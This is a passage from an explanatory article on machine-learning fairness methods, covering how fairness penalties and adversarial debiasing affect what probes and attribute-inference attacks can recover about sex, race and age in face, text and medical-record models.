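The count of 71 out of 72 is less broad than it sounds, because only 16 of the pairs have sex or age as the protected attribute. The others use attributes such as black hair or eyeglasses, which the law doesn't protect, though they still show how networks respond to a penalty. Tau also measures how consistently the accuracy rises, so a high tau can accompany a small rise. The rise tended to be more moderate when the unpenalized network had a very large outcome gap, perhaps because such a network already separates the groups. There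 were exceptions, and in a few cases where the unpenalized network had almost no gap, the penalty still made the attribute much easier to recover.

Lohaus and colleagues also found the effect in MobileNetV3-Small, a much smaller network, and on FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 photos labeled by race, gender and age. A penalty that used the size of the gap instead of its square gave the same tendency, but fewer significant results.

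The effect also occurred without a fairness penalty. A pre-processing method called "massaging" changes some borderline labels from no to yes in the disadvantaged group and from yes to no in the other group, then trains an ordinary network on the altered labels. The more labels it changed, the easier the attribute was to recover, especially when the attribute was sex. This makes sense because a network can reproduce labels shifted by sex only if it can tell the sexes apart. An auditor who finds no fairness term in the training code therefore can't rule out the effect.

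### Merging two heads into one

Lohaus and colleagues tested whether the decisions depend on Z, something a probe can't show. They built a network that uses an estimate of Z by design, then checked whether the penalized networks behaved like it.

Their network has two output heads on the same last layer. The task head *f* learns to predict, say, attractiveness. The group head *g* learns to predict sex, with 1 for men and 0 for women. Training minimizes the sum of the task loss and the squared error (*g* − Z)². The squared error keeps *g* close to 0 or 1 on most photos, so it works almost like a switch. The combined score is:

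*F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂*

With *a*₁ = 2 and *a*₂ = −1, *F* is the task score plus 1 for a man (*g* = 1) and the task score minus 1 for a woman (*g* = 0). The answer is yes when *F* is above zero, so a man needs a task score above −1 and a woman needs one above 1. Men and women therefore have separate cutoffs, which differ by *a*₁.

Both heads are linear functions of the same 2,048 numbers, so they collapse into one. Substitute *f* = *w*_f·*z* + *b*_f and *g* = *w*_g·*z* + *b*_g into the combined score and collect the terms:

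*F(x) = (w_f + a₁w_g)·z + (b_f + a₁b_g + a₂)*

The first bracket is a list of 2,048 weights and the second is a constant. A developer can use these as the weights and bias of a single output head and delete the two original heads. The resulting network makes exactly the same decisions as the two-headed version and has the same architecture as a network that never had a group head.

An example with three weights shows why reading the merged weights doesn't reveal the group term. Let *w*_f = (0.9, −0.4, 0.3) and *w*_g = (−0.2, 0.5, 0.1), with *a*₁ = 2. The merged weights are (0.5, 0.6, 0.5). Suppose an auditor has these three numbers and has even worked out *w*_g exactly, by training a probe. Each row of this table gives a task head and a group correction that add up to the same merged weights:

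| Task head *w*_f | Group correction *a*₁ | Merged weights |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, −0.4, 0.3) | 2, in favor of men | (0.5, 0.6, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0.6, 0.5) | 0, no correction | (0.5, 0.6, 0.5) |
| (0.3, 1.1, 0.6) | −1, in favor of women | (0.5, 0.6, 0.5) |

Any other value of *a*₁ would give the same merged weights if the task head changed to match. An auditor can't tell from the merged weights which row describes the actual training, because that depends on what the task head would have been without the correction, and finding that out requires a comparison model. A correlation between the merged weights and the group direction doesn't help much either, since a task head trained without any fairness penalty will also correlate with that direction if the task is related to sex.

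Lohaus and colleagues proposed the merged network as a useful method in its own right. The developer trains once, then searches for the *a*₁ and *a*₂ that give the best accuracy within a chosen gap on held-out photos, whereas changing λ requires training a new network. On eight CelebA tasks with sex as the protected attribute, merging reached an 80% reduction in the gap every time, at about the same accuracy as the explicitly separate cutoffs of Lipton and colleagues. The squared penalty reached that reduction on only one task, and massaging on four.

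On "attractive", the squared penalty got stuck at a gap of about 10 percentage points, possibly because the slope of a squared gap shrinks along with the gap. The penalty without the square keeps its full slope, but on the smaller network it often collapsed into trivial answers, and its accuracy for "smiling" was 49.97%.

### Rebuilding one model from another

A penalized network and a merged network have the same architecture, so the remaining test was whether they make the same decisions. Lohaus and colleagues took the two already trained heads, *f* and *g*, and for each penalized network fitted only two numbers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, to match its yes-or-no decisions as closely as possible.

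Two networks that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, classify some photos differently, so a perfect copy was unlikely. A copy should therefore be judged against how well a retrained network would match the original. For each λ, Lohaus and colleagues trained five penalized networks with different seeds and used a sixth network as the standard for comparison.

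For the "attractive" label, the merged heads matched the penalized networks about as well as the sixth network did at every value of λ. A photo's ordinary task score and inferred sex alone therefore predicted the penalized network's answer roughly as well as repeating the fairness training did.

They also ran the reconstruction backwards. Starting from a penalized network's score *r*(*x*), they subtracted a multiple of the group head and a constant:

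*r(x) − b₁g(x) − b₂*

With suitable values of *b*₁ and *b*₂, this reproduced the answers of a network trained without a penalty, again about as well as retraining would. The penalty seems not to have destroyed the original, unequal classifier, since removing a term for sex could restore most of it.

The copies of the fairest massaged networks for "smiling" were slightly worse than retraining, and so were the attempts to recover the ordinary "attractive" classifier from the smaller network. The copies of the penalized ResNet50 networks for "young" were also worse than retraining.

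The two heads belong to a separate network, so their matching decisions don't prove that the penalized network uses the same mechanism. The mechanism makes little difference to the people in the photos, though, and Lohaus and colleagues argue that this kind of systematic behavior is also what matters under US discrimination law.

An auditor with an ordinary query interface could do the part of the test that copies a penalized network, since it takes only the network's yes-or-no answers. But the auditor also has to train the two-headed network, which takes a large set of similar photos labeled for both the task and Z. Getting labeled data is easy for celebrity faces, but for loan applications the auditor would usually have to ask the lender for its records.

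### Swapping the inferred group

An auditor can use the reconstruction to test whether a person would have received a different answer if the network had classified them as a member of the other group. For each test photo, Lohaus and colleagues kept the task score *f*(*x*), replaced the group head's output with the median output for the other group, and checked whether the answer changed.

With *a*₁ = 2 and *a*₂ = −1, a man whose task score is 0.3 gets a yes, because 0.3 + 2 − 1 = 1.3. If the classifier treats him as a woman, his total is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and he gets a no. A man with a task score of 1.5 gets a yes either way. The answer changes only for people whose task scores lie between the two cutoffs, −1 and 1, so the swap test counts the people in that range.

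The swap changed up to about 30% of all answers from the fairest networks trained to classify faces as "attractive". This share rose steadily as the penalty got stronger and the gap got smaller. Within each group, every change went in the same direction, so one group only gained from the swap and the other only lost. With massaging on the smaller network, the share reached 35%.

By comparison, retraining with a new seed changed roughly 7% of the answers. The 30% changed by the swap is therefore too large to be noise from a copy that was inaccurate near the cutoff. Seed noise also would not push each group in a single direction.

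The swap changes an input to the copy, not to the penalized network, and the two disagree about some photos. Lohaus and colleagues therefore don't claim to know that any particular person got a different answer because of their sex. But far more people are affected than random variation can explain, so some individuals very probably were treated differently.

For "smiling", the researchers couldn't reach even that conclusion. The penalty reduced the gap between men and women only from about 15 percentage points to about 10. The swap changed a small share of answers, too close to the effect of a new seed to tell whether the classifier treated men and women differently. One would expect this result if the correction for sex grows with the size of the gap it closes. It also means that the method works best where a penalty has greatly reduced the gap, and that it can miss a small correction altogether.

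The swap isolates the correction for sex that the fairness training added, which is what an audit of the fairness method needs. It does not fully show whether a man would have got a different answer as a woman, because it holds the task score *f*(*x*) fixed. The task head computes that score from the face and was trained on labels that favored women. If it gives higher scores to typically feminine features, the swap leaves that advantage in place.

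### Later tests and the limits of the finding

Shkabrii and colleagues ran the closest later test of the claim by Lohaus and colleagues, using a method of their own called FairSplit. FairSplit divides the last layer into a part that the output head uses and a part that it doesn't, and pushes information about Z into the unused part. On the CelebA "attractive" task, a linear probe on the whole layer recovered sex with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the same kind of network without fairness training. This increase only weakly supports the claim, because FairSplit directly trains the network to store information about sex in the unused part.

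Training pushed the part that the output head uses toward independence from sex, and the gap in decisions fell from 52.8 to 18.3 percentage points. The probe still recovered sex from this part with 88.2% accuracy, slightly higher than its accuracy on the whole layer of the ordinary network. That difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

Shkabrii and colleagues also probed networks trained with other fairness methods, including penalties on the predictions. The networks predicted income on the Adult dataset, age from photos on UTKFace, and reoffending on COMPAS. The figures are the linear probe's accuracy in percent, averaged so that each group counts equally.

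| Training method | Adult, sex (chance 50) | UTKFace, race (chance 33) | COMPAS, sex and age group (chance 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 71.7 | 69.4 | 45.1 |
| HSIC penalty on predictions | 72.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 80.0 | 70.0 | 48.7 |
| FairSplit, part used for decisions | 60.5 | 48.9 | 25.3 |

The HSIC penalty left the attribute about as decodable as before on Adult and COMPAS and made race harder to recover on UTKFace. Two other methods, available only for Adult, raised the probe's accuracy by two and four points. So the strong pattern from CelebA did not hold for every penalty and dataset. The comparison isn't a direct replication, because it uses one chosen strength for each method instead of a range of λ, none of its penalties is the squared gap, and its three datasets don't include CelebA.

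The results also depend on the type of probe. Shkabrii and colleagues repeated the test with a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses. On Adult, it recovered sex with between 78.5% and 80.6% accuracy whatever the training method. Adversarial debiasing raised the neural probe's accuracy by only one point, compared with more than eight points for the linear probe. On that dataset, fairness training mostly rearranged information about sex that the network would have held without it. Rearrangement could also explain part of the rise that Lohaus and colleagues found with linear probes. It can affect a classifier's decisions as much as added information can, because a linear output head can use only linearly readable information.

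Probes also commonly recover protected attributes with high accuracy from networks that had no fairness training. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained ordinary networks to detect two heart and lung conditions on chest X-rays. Their best probes for the patient's sex reached an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. They argue that medically useful features will often reveal group membership because symptoms or rates of disease differ between groups. A single high probe score in the face experiments would therefore have shown little about the effect of fairness training. The evidence for that effect is the rise in probe scores with λ, together with the swap test.

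*FAIRER* (2023) scores how much the internal basis for a network's decisions differs between two groups. On Adult, the score fell as a penalty on the outputs got stronger, but only "to some extent". That basis could become more similar across the groups even as Z became easier to read, so this result is compatible with the earlier finding. Both results indicate that acting on the outputs gives a developer only loose control over what happens inside the network.

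*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) builds the merged heads into an open-source toolkit. Lohaus and colleagues had used the technique only for demographic parity (Chris Russell worked on both projects). The toolkit extends it to other criteria, including equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates. Penalties work poorly for this criterion in deep networks. A large network often makes almost no errors on its training photos, so there is no gap in error rates for a penalty to reduce, and the gap reappears on new photos. Choosing the cutoffs on held-out data avoids this problem.

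On CelebA tasks closely related to gender, Delaney and colleagues' toolkit cut the average gap in true-positive rates from 26.4 to 3.9 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.8%. It did less well on short texts such as tweets. The researchers think gender and religion are probably much harder to infer from these texts than gender is from a face, but they mainly blame a shortage of examples, because using people's recorded group instead of the inferred one brought no reliable improvement. They describe the method as a form of positive discrimination that alters scores according to perceived protected characteristics.

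Lohaus and colleagues showed that some fairness methods treat people differently by inferred group on some datasets, and they say that this need not hold for all methods. They tested only demographic parity. Their data consisted of faces, from which a network can infer sex almost perfectly. A network trained with a fairness penalty on forms that contain few clues to sex would have less information about sex to use.

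They also made no such claim about methods that train a representation to hide Z, as many adversarial methods do. If the training succeeds, a probe on the last layer should find no information about Z, and a group head would have none to use. They did not run the reconstruction or the swap test on such networks and did not expect the same behavior there.

Parikh and colleagues doubt that hiding Z would end the different treatment. Suppose that among patients with a disease, the men tend to be more seriously ill than the women. To give both sexes the same distribution of representations, a network has to place a seriously ill man where it places a moderately ill woman. Two equally ill patients then get different representations because of their sex, even though a probe can no longer predict sex from those representations. To do this, the network has to distinguish the sexes somewhere before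 the last layer. Lohaus and colleagues did not establish whether networks trained to hide Z still carry it in their earlier layers.

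## Text and image models trained against an adversary

A network trained with a fairness penalty can still separate men from women internally, as long as its decisions are balanced between them. Adversarial debiasing can penalize the separation itself if the adversary's input is the network's internal representation. In tests on tweets, photos and medical records, this usually removes some of the information about race, sex or age, but seldom all of it. The adversary's score does not reliably indicate how much is left.

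### Alternating updates and the gradient-reversal layer

The network has three parts. An encoder turns the input into a representation, a task head makes the prediction from it, and the adversary predicts the protected attribute Z from the same numbers. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust the adversary so that it predicts Z better.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and adjust the encoder so that the adversary predicts Z worse.
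3. Adjust the encoder and the task head so that the task prediction improves.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained against an adversary. The network estimates a mouse's age from its gene activity, while the adversary predicts the mouse's sex, the tissue, the measuring platform and the study the sample came from. In every round, the adversary gets five updates and the encoder, which produces the representation, gets two, followed by an update for age prediction. The adversary is updated more often because a weak one would miss information that remains in the representation. The adversary and encoder also take smaller training steps than the age predictor, since large steps can make their training oscillate without converging.

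A gradient-reversal layer merges the three steps into one. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, placed one between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation to the adversary unchanged. Training then works backwards from the losses to compute slopes, each of which gives the change in a loss if some number inside the network rose slightly. The layer multiplies the slopes of the adversary's loss by −α before they reach the encoder. For example, if the adversary's loss would fall by 0.3 for each unit by which one number in the representation rises, the slope is −0.3. With α = 1, the encoder receives +0.3 instead, so training lowers that number and the adversary's loss rises. The adversary keeps improving because its own weights lie beyond the layer and receive the ordinary slopes.

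### The projection term

A change to the weights that improves the task can also make the adversary more accurate. If the task gains enough from the change, ordinary adversarial training makes it anyway. The update rule of Zhang and colleagues prevents this. Write *p* for the gradient of the task loss and *q* for the gradient of the adversary's loss (a gradient is a list of slopes, one for each of the model's weights). The weights then move in the direction opposite to:

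*p − proj_q(p) − αq*

The middle term, proj_q(p), is the part of *p* that lies along *q*. Subtracting it leaves the part of the task gradient that has no effect on the adversary. The last term increases the adversary's loss.

In a model with two weights, if *p* = (2, 2), *q* = (1, 0) and α = 0.5, the projection is (2, 0). The table shows how the weights move under three rules and how fast each loss changes as a result.

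| Rule | Weights move by | Task loss | Adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient only | (−2, −2) | −8 | −2 |
| Task gradient and α term | (−1.5, −2) | −7 | −1.5 |
| Full rule with projection | (0.5, −2) | −3 | +0.5 |

Under the second rule the adversary still benefits, even though the rule contains a term meant to hurt it. Under the full rule, the adversary's loss always rises at a rate of α times the squared length of *q*, because the projection has taken out everything else that acts along *q*. The task still improves here, but more slowly. (All of this holds for a small step against a fixed adversary, which then gets its own turn to learn.)

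Even with the projection, Zhang and colleagues had trouble training a model to satisfy equalised odds on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Their first attempts got stuck, often at solutions closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. Increasing α with the square root of the number of steps and shrinking the step size over time helped. Their proofs also assume loss functions with a mathematically convenient shape, which they acknowledge most neural networks don't have.

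They trained the income model once with the adversary and once without, so anyone can see what the method changed. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates of men and women nearly matched:

| Error rate | Women, without → with adversary | Men, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2.5% → 6.5% | 9.2% → 7.0% |
| False negatives | 44.9% → 44.6% | 36.7% → 43.5% |

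In the second row, the gap closed because the model missed more high-earning men than before, while still missing high-earning women about as often.

### What the adversary gets to see

The model in that experiment was a logistic regression, which has no hidden layer where information about Z could remain. The toolkits built on the method add one. AIF360's classifier has 200 hidden units by default, and Fairlearn's examples use 50 or 200. In both toolkits the adversary doesn't receive the hidden layer's activations, so nothing in the objective trains that layer to remove information about Z. The face experiments of Lohaus and colleagues suggest that it might even gain some, though they used a penalty instead of an adversary. A developer or auditor has to train a probe to find out how much information the layer contains.

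Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how an adversary that sees only outputs can put information about gender into the weights. They trained a small model to complete analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to what?" Each word is a vector, and simple addition and subtraction give a first answer *v*. The model then outputs:

*v − w(w·v)*

"Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning" describes a model that completes word analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to what?" The model combines the embeddings of the three given words into a vector *v*, then subtracts the component of *v* along a learned vector *w*. The adversary tries to predict the gender component of the correct answer from the result. Without an adversary, *w* was almost unrelated to the direction that separates male from female words (a dot product of 0.08). With the adversary, the dot product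 was 0.55. The outputs contain less information about gender because the weights now contain an approximate gender direction, which the model subtracts. For the doctor analogy, the nearest answers changed from "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée" to "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician".

In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017), Beutel, Chen and colleagues attached the adversary to a hidden layer of 128 units. They say this appears to be a stronger condition than equal outcomes and can reduce accuracy more.

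They also found that the adversary needs little data. On Adult, 500 people with a recorded sex, about 1.5% of the training set, were usually enough to narrow the outcome gaps noticeably. A sample with equal numbers of men and women had a stronger and steadier effect than a random sample, and an adversary trained only on high earners mainly equalised the true-positive rates. A developer may therefore hold Z for only a small separate file of people, and an auditor who wants to repeat the training needs that file as well as the main dataset.

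Beutel and colleagues judged their models by gaps in outcomes. They didn't test whether a new classifier could still predict sex from the hidden layer.

### A fresh attacker on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg did run that check. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and produces one vector for the whole text. Its tasks included predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and whether it had mentioned another user, after the emojis or mentions were deleted. The protected attributes were the author's race, gender and age, each with two values. The race labels came from a statistical model of location and wording, so they partly reflect dialect, which makes race unusually easy to predict from text. The data were balanced, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

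After adversarial training they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its representations. This classifier, the attacker, had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets. On the emoji task, the adversary stood at 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, and the attacker then reached 56.0%. The other tasks gave similar results (all figures are percentages):

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without → with adversary |
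|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 → 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 → 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 → 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 → 72.5 |

Even if an attacker can predict race from the representation with only 56% accuracy, a system built on that representation can still treat the groups unequally. Suppose the system said yes to everyone the attacker labels as white. If the attacker is right about 56% of each group, 56% of white authors and 44% of Black authors would get a yes, a gap of 12 percentage points. At 63.1% accuracy, the gap would be about 26 points.

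The encoder and adversary may have overfitted, removing protected information from the encodings of the training tweets but not from those of new ones. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training attackers on nine-tenths of the training tweets and scoring them on the rest. The attackers still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the information remained in the encodings of the training tweets too. On 166,000 tweets not used to train the emoji model, the attacker scored 59.7%, higher than before.

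They then strengthened the adversary in several ways:

- **Size.** Five larger adversaries, with up to 8,000 hidden units in place of 300, all left race at least as easy to recover on the emoji task. The best sizes for the other attributes brought gender down to 55.4% and age to 54.3%.
- **Weight.** Raising α didn't help with race either. At α = 5 the emoji classifier itself fell to guessing.
- **Number.** Five adversaries at once, each with a different random start, lowered the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%. With ten, the main task would not train at all.

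No setting worked best in every case, and combining settings brought no further gain. Real records are also less balanced than the ones used here. When Elazar and Goldberg correlated race with sentiment in the training data, race was still recoverable with 60.6% accuracy after training against the ordinary adversary, and with 63.8% to 69.4% accuracy after training against the larger ones.

To find where the information about race was stored, Elazar and Goldberg combined parts of two encoders, one trained against five adversaries and the other against none. With word vectors from the encoder trained without adversaries and the network that combines them from the other, an attacker predicted race with 59.3% accuracy. The opposite combination gave 67.8%, so most of the information came from the network that combines the word vectors. Rare words seem to have contributed too, since tweets that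 nearly every attacker classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. They suggest that a word which seldom appears in training gets too few updates for the adversary to have much effect on its vector.

### Why beating one adversary proves little

The encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains against it. For example, the representation might include a number that is +1 for men and −1 for women. Once the adversary learns to read this number, training pushes the encoder to swap the signs, and the adversary is wrong about everyone until it learns the new signs. Over many swaps, its accuracy averages about 50%, even though the number always identifies everyone's sex. An attacker trained after the encoder is frozen only has to learn the final signs.

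In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) used a training term that penalized the encoder whenever the adversary gave a high probability to the correct group. With only two groups, the encoder came to produce representations for which the adversary picked the opposite group. The group information was intact, since anyone could recover it by reversing the adversary's answers. For two-group attributes, the researchers dropped this term and kept one that rewards the encoder when the adversary's predicted probabilities are close to even.

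An adversary may also be too simple to detect the protected information in a representation. Suppose the representation is a single number, which is −2 or 2 for men and −1 or 1 for women, with each value equally likely within its group. Both groups average zero, so a logistic regression learns a slope of zero and gives everyone a 50% chance of being a man. An attacker that uses the distance from zero classifies everyone correctly.

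The third cause is a correlation in the data between Z and what the model has to predict. Hiding Z completely then makes the predictions worse, so training settles on a compromise that hides Z only partly. Paul and colleagues give this, along with limited adversary capacity, as a reason attributes stay recoverable.

The last two causes don't explain the main tweet results well, because the attacker had the same design as the adversary and the balanced data contained no overall link between race and the task. The moving target explains them better, though Elazar and Goldberg's tests don't prove it. Whatever the cause, a failed attack shows only that one classifier, with one design and one set of examples, found nothing, so its score is a lower limit on the information present.

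### Medical records, faces and scenes

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) studied the subject as a privacy problem. Some apps run the first part of a model on the user's phone and send only the representation to a server, because developers hope it reveals less than the original photo or record. Song and Shmatikov trained models on seven datasets with and without an adversary on the representation, then attacked the representations with a classifier of the same design as the adversary. They note that earlier researchers reported better protection, but had tested with logistic regression, which is weaker than the adversary used in training.

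Three of their datasets show how much the result varies. The health model predicts a patient's mortality risk from medical records, and the attribute is the patient's age band, one of nine. The face model predicts gender, and the attribute is race. The scene model predicts whether a photo shows an indoor or outdoor scene, and the attribute is the exact type of scene. "Guess" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

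| Accuracy in percent | Health, age band | Faces, race | Scenes, type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 16.0 | 42.5 | 1.4 |
| Attack, no adversary in training | 32.5 | 62.2 | 31.0 |
| Attack, after adversarial training | 32.0 | 53.3 | 12.6 |
| Attack with de-censoring | 32.6 | 59.4 | 19.7 |
| Main task, without → with adversary | 84.3 → 80.2 | 90.4 → 90.2 | 91.4 → 90.8 |

On the health records, adversarial training lowered accuracy by four points and hid almost none of the protected-attribute information. It appeared to hide much more on the photos, but Song and Shmatikov used a better attack and showed that it had hidden less than it seemed.

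The attack, called de-censoring, takes three steps. The attacker needs examples with known attributes and the ability to run the encoder on them.

1. Train a separate model to predict the attribute from the original inputs, and keep its internal features.
2. Run the same inputs through the protected encoder, and train a small network to convert each representation into those features.
3. Train the final classifier on the converted representations.

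The converter's only input is the protected representation, so it can't add information about a person. It can only make the information already there easier to learn from. On the face data, adversarial training had lowered the attack's accuracy by 8.9 points, and de-censoring restored 6.1 of those points, so much of the apparent protection had only made the information harder for one type of attacker to use.

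Increasing the adversary's weight didn't solve the problem. On the faces, it made race easier to infer, perhaps because the adversary came to dominate training. A method without an adversary, which limits how much the representation retains about both the attribute and the input in general, did better on some datasets. On the scenes, the attack was then only 2.3% accurate, close to guessing, and de-censoring raised that only to 3.1%. Accuracy on the main task was still 89.8%. On the faces, the method did no better than the adversary against the plain attack, but de-censoring raised the attack's accuracy by only one point. Training can therefore remove information about an attribute, sometimes nearly all of it, but the tradeoff depends on the task.

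An adversary can't learn to detect a group that is missing from its training data. Song and Shmatikov trained four gender classifiers without an adversary, each on faces of a single race. They could still use the classifiers' representations to tell white, Black, Asian and Indian faces apart with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, compared with 62.2% when the training data included all the races. Features that help classify gender evidently help classify race too. A lender whose past customers nearly all belong to one group couldn't use an adversary to remove the differences that appear once people from other groups apply.

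They also tested layers below the last one, a question Lohaus and colleagues had left open. They took a gender classifier trained on photos of 500 celebrities and tried to retrain it to recognize individuals. With a full-strength adversary on the last hidden layer, an earlier layer still gave them a head start of up to 5.6 percentage points over training from scratch. An equally strong adversary on the first layer removed the head start, but the gender classifier lost 45 points of accuracy. The head start measures how useful a layer is for learning a new task, which is a looser test than a probe, but the results suggest that an adversary removes information mainly from the layer to which the developer attaches it.

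### Later attempts

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues built their method around that pattern. They kept BERT, a widely used language model, as the encoder and added a small network after it, called the scrubber. The task head and the adversary received only the scrubber's output. On most of eight datasets, probes of that output predicted protected attributes little better than chance, with little loss on the main task. On tweets, for example, probes recovered gender and age about as poorly from the scrubber's output as from random numbers.

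Race was again the hardest attribute to remove. On the tweets Elazar and Goldberg had used for race, a probe scored 8.2 points above chance, down from 31.2 without an adversary. Elazar and Goldberg's best model had left 4.8 points, but their weaker encoder had started from only 14.5. The leak was larger at BERT's own output, one step before the scrubber, where the probe's F1 score was 69.7, compared with 58.2 after the scrubber. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and guessing scores 50. An auditor who probes only the layer the developer recommends would miss the larger leak.

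Their figures also show that ordinary training can change how well a probe detects a protected attribute, even before any fairness training. In short biographies, a probe of the original BERT detected gender with an F1 score of 99.2. Training the model to predict the person's occupation lowered this to 62.3, and the scrubber lowered it further to 57.1. On the race tweets, ordinary training for sentiment raised the score from 74.3 to 81.7. Someone who compared the scrubbed biography model with the original BERT would credit the scrubber with the whole 42-point drop, although it caused only about 5 points of it.

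Hiding an attribute in a hidden layer should also make the model's answers reveal less about it. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in networks that name the objects or actions in photos of people, using an attacker that guesses the person's gender from the network's answers. An adversary on the last convolutional layer cut the attacker's accuracy from 70.5% to 64.9% for objects and from 76.9% to 62.7% for actions. The adversary was less effective when applied to an earlier layer or used to mask parts of the photo itself.

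Some of the remaining gender information is unavoidable, because even a perfect list of objects gives a clue to gender if more women than men appear in photos with plates. Wang and colleagues therefore compared each network's output with the correct labels, after adding random errors to the labels until they were as inaccurate as the network. The object network revealed 9.9 points more about gender than this benchmark before adversarial training and 4.6 points more afterwards. For the action network, the excess fell from 20.5 points to 6.6. Balancing the photos so that each object or action appeared about equally often with men and women did not reduce the excess. The networks could still detect unlabeled things that correlate with gender, such as children in the background of cooking scenes.

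The mouse study of Paul and colleagues is a recent example of a familiar pattern. While the adversary was active, its loss rose and then leveled off, and its predictions became much less correlated with the true attributes. Afterwards, a plain logistic regression still recovered a considerable amount of information about sex, tissue, platform and study. Paul and colleagues varied the adversarial pressure, α, from 0 to 50. The regression mostly did worse as α rose, though not at every step, and the attributes stayed detectable. As α rose, errors across tissues first became more even and then less even, probably because the training had begun to remove useful biological signal.

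The scrubber came close to removing gender and age from tweets, but Shkabrii and colleagues found that adversarial debiasing made sex easier for a linear probe to predict on the Adult data. An auditor who knows only that a developer "used adversarial debiasing" therefore knows almost nothing about what the representation contains. The useful evidence is the score of a newly trained attacker, the attacker's design, the layer it used as input, and the score of the same attacker on a comparison model.

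### Guarantees that cover a whole class of attackers

Testing one attacker after another never ends, so some researchers have looked for proofs. Linear concept erasure gives one for attackers that use a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. In its simplest form, a developer computes the average representation *z* of men and of women in a finished network, takes the difference *d* between the two averages, and removes that direction from everyone's representation:

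*z − d(z·d)/(d·d)*

Both groups then have the same average, which is enough for the proof. A linear attacker gives each person the score *w·z + b*. For the usual training losses, which are convex (bowl-shaped), the average loss in a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. That average score is the same for men and women, so the attacker can't achieve a lower loss than by giving everyone the same score.

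The analogy model of Zhang and colleagues does something similar with a direction learned in training. The erasure formula's guarantee is exact on the data used to compute the averages, but it is narrow. In the earlier example with men at −2 or 2 and women at −1 or 1, the averages are already equal, so the formula changes nothing. An attacker that measures the distance from zero can still tell all the men from the women, and so could the network's later layers. Some linear rules can also still do better than chance, because the proof concerns the loss and not the number of correct answers. For example, labeling everyone above 1.5 a man and everyone else a woman is right for 75% of these people.

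Fair normalizing flows aim to protect against every possible attacker. The protection depends on the distance *D* between the two groups' distributions of representations, which is the largest difference in how often any given set of representations occurs in each group. With groups of equal size, no attacker can be right more often than (1 + *D*)/2, and no decision based on the representation can have a parity gap larger than *D*. The tweet attacker's 56% accuracy showed that *D* was at least 12 percentage points. A certificate instead gives an upper bound on *D*.

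Nobody can compute *D* for an ordinary network. A normalizing flow is a reversible network, so a developer who knows how likely each input is can calculate exactly how likely each output is. The developer trains one flow for each group and makes the two sets of outputs similar. In practice the developer has to estimate how likely the inputs are, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. The complete model also isn't group-blind, because it needs each person's Z to choose the right flow when it makes a decision.

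FARE, short for "fairness with restricted encoders", makes *D* easy to estimate by allowing only a few different representations. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. Suppose there are three cells:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Women | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Here *D* is 10 percentage points. No classifier trained on the cells can have a parity gap above 10 points, and no attacker can guess sex from the cells with more than 55% accuracy. The true shares are unknown, so FARE adds a margin for sampling error and gives a limit that holds with high probability for new people from the same population. The limit doesn't apply to a population that differs from the one sampled, and the method discards the detail inside each cell.

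An auditor could check such a limit without the original training data, using a fresh sample of people whose Z is known. The limit covers anything computed from the representation, but not the encoder itself. When a tree sorts people so evenly, the positions of its splits depend on the developer's records of everyone's sex.

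## Attribute-inference attacks on fair classifiers

The attackers in the tweet and photo experiments could read a network's internal representation. Most outsiders see only its decision or score, which usually reveals less about race or sex after fairness training. But an attacker who also has the model from before that training can learn more from the two models together than from either alone.

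An attribute-inference attack uses a model to infer a particular person's protected attribute, Z. The attacker gives the model data about people whose Z is known, then trains a classifier to predict Z from what the model computes. An output attack uses the model's decision or score. A representation attack uses the network's internal activations, so it needs deeper access, and it is the same procedure as training a probe. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) gives the example of a model built to predict eye color from profile pictures that also reveals ethnicity.

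An attack's accuracy means little without a baseline. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, recommends comparing it with the accuracy of guesses based on group sizes and on proxies. In one widely used census dataset, 90% of the people are white, so always guessing "white" is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy within each group. Always guessing "white" scores 50% on this measure.

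### Why equal decisions reveal little

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, proved an exact limit for attacks on yes-or-no decisions:

*best balanced accuracy = (1 + parity gap) / 2*

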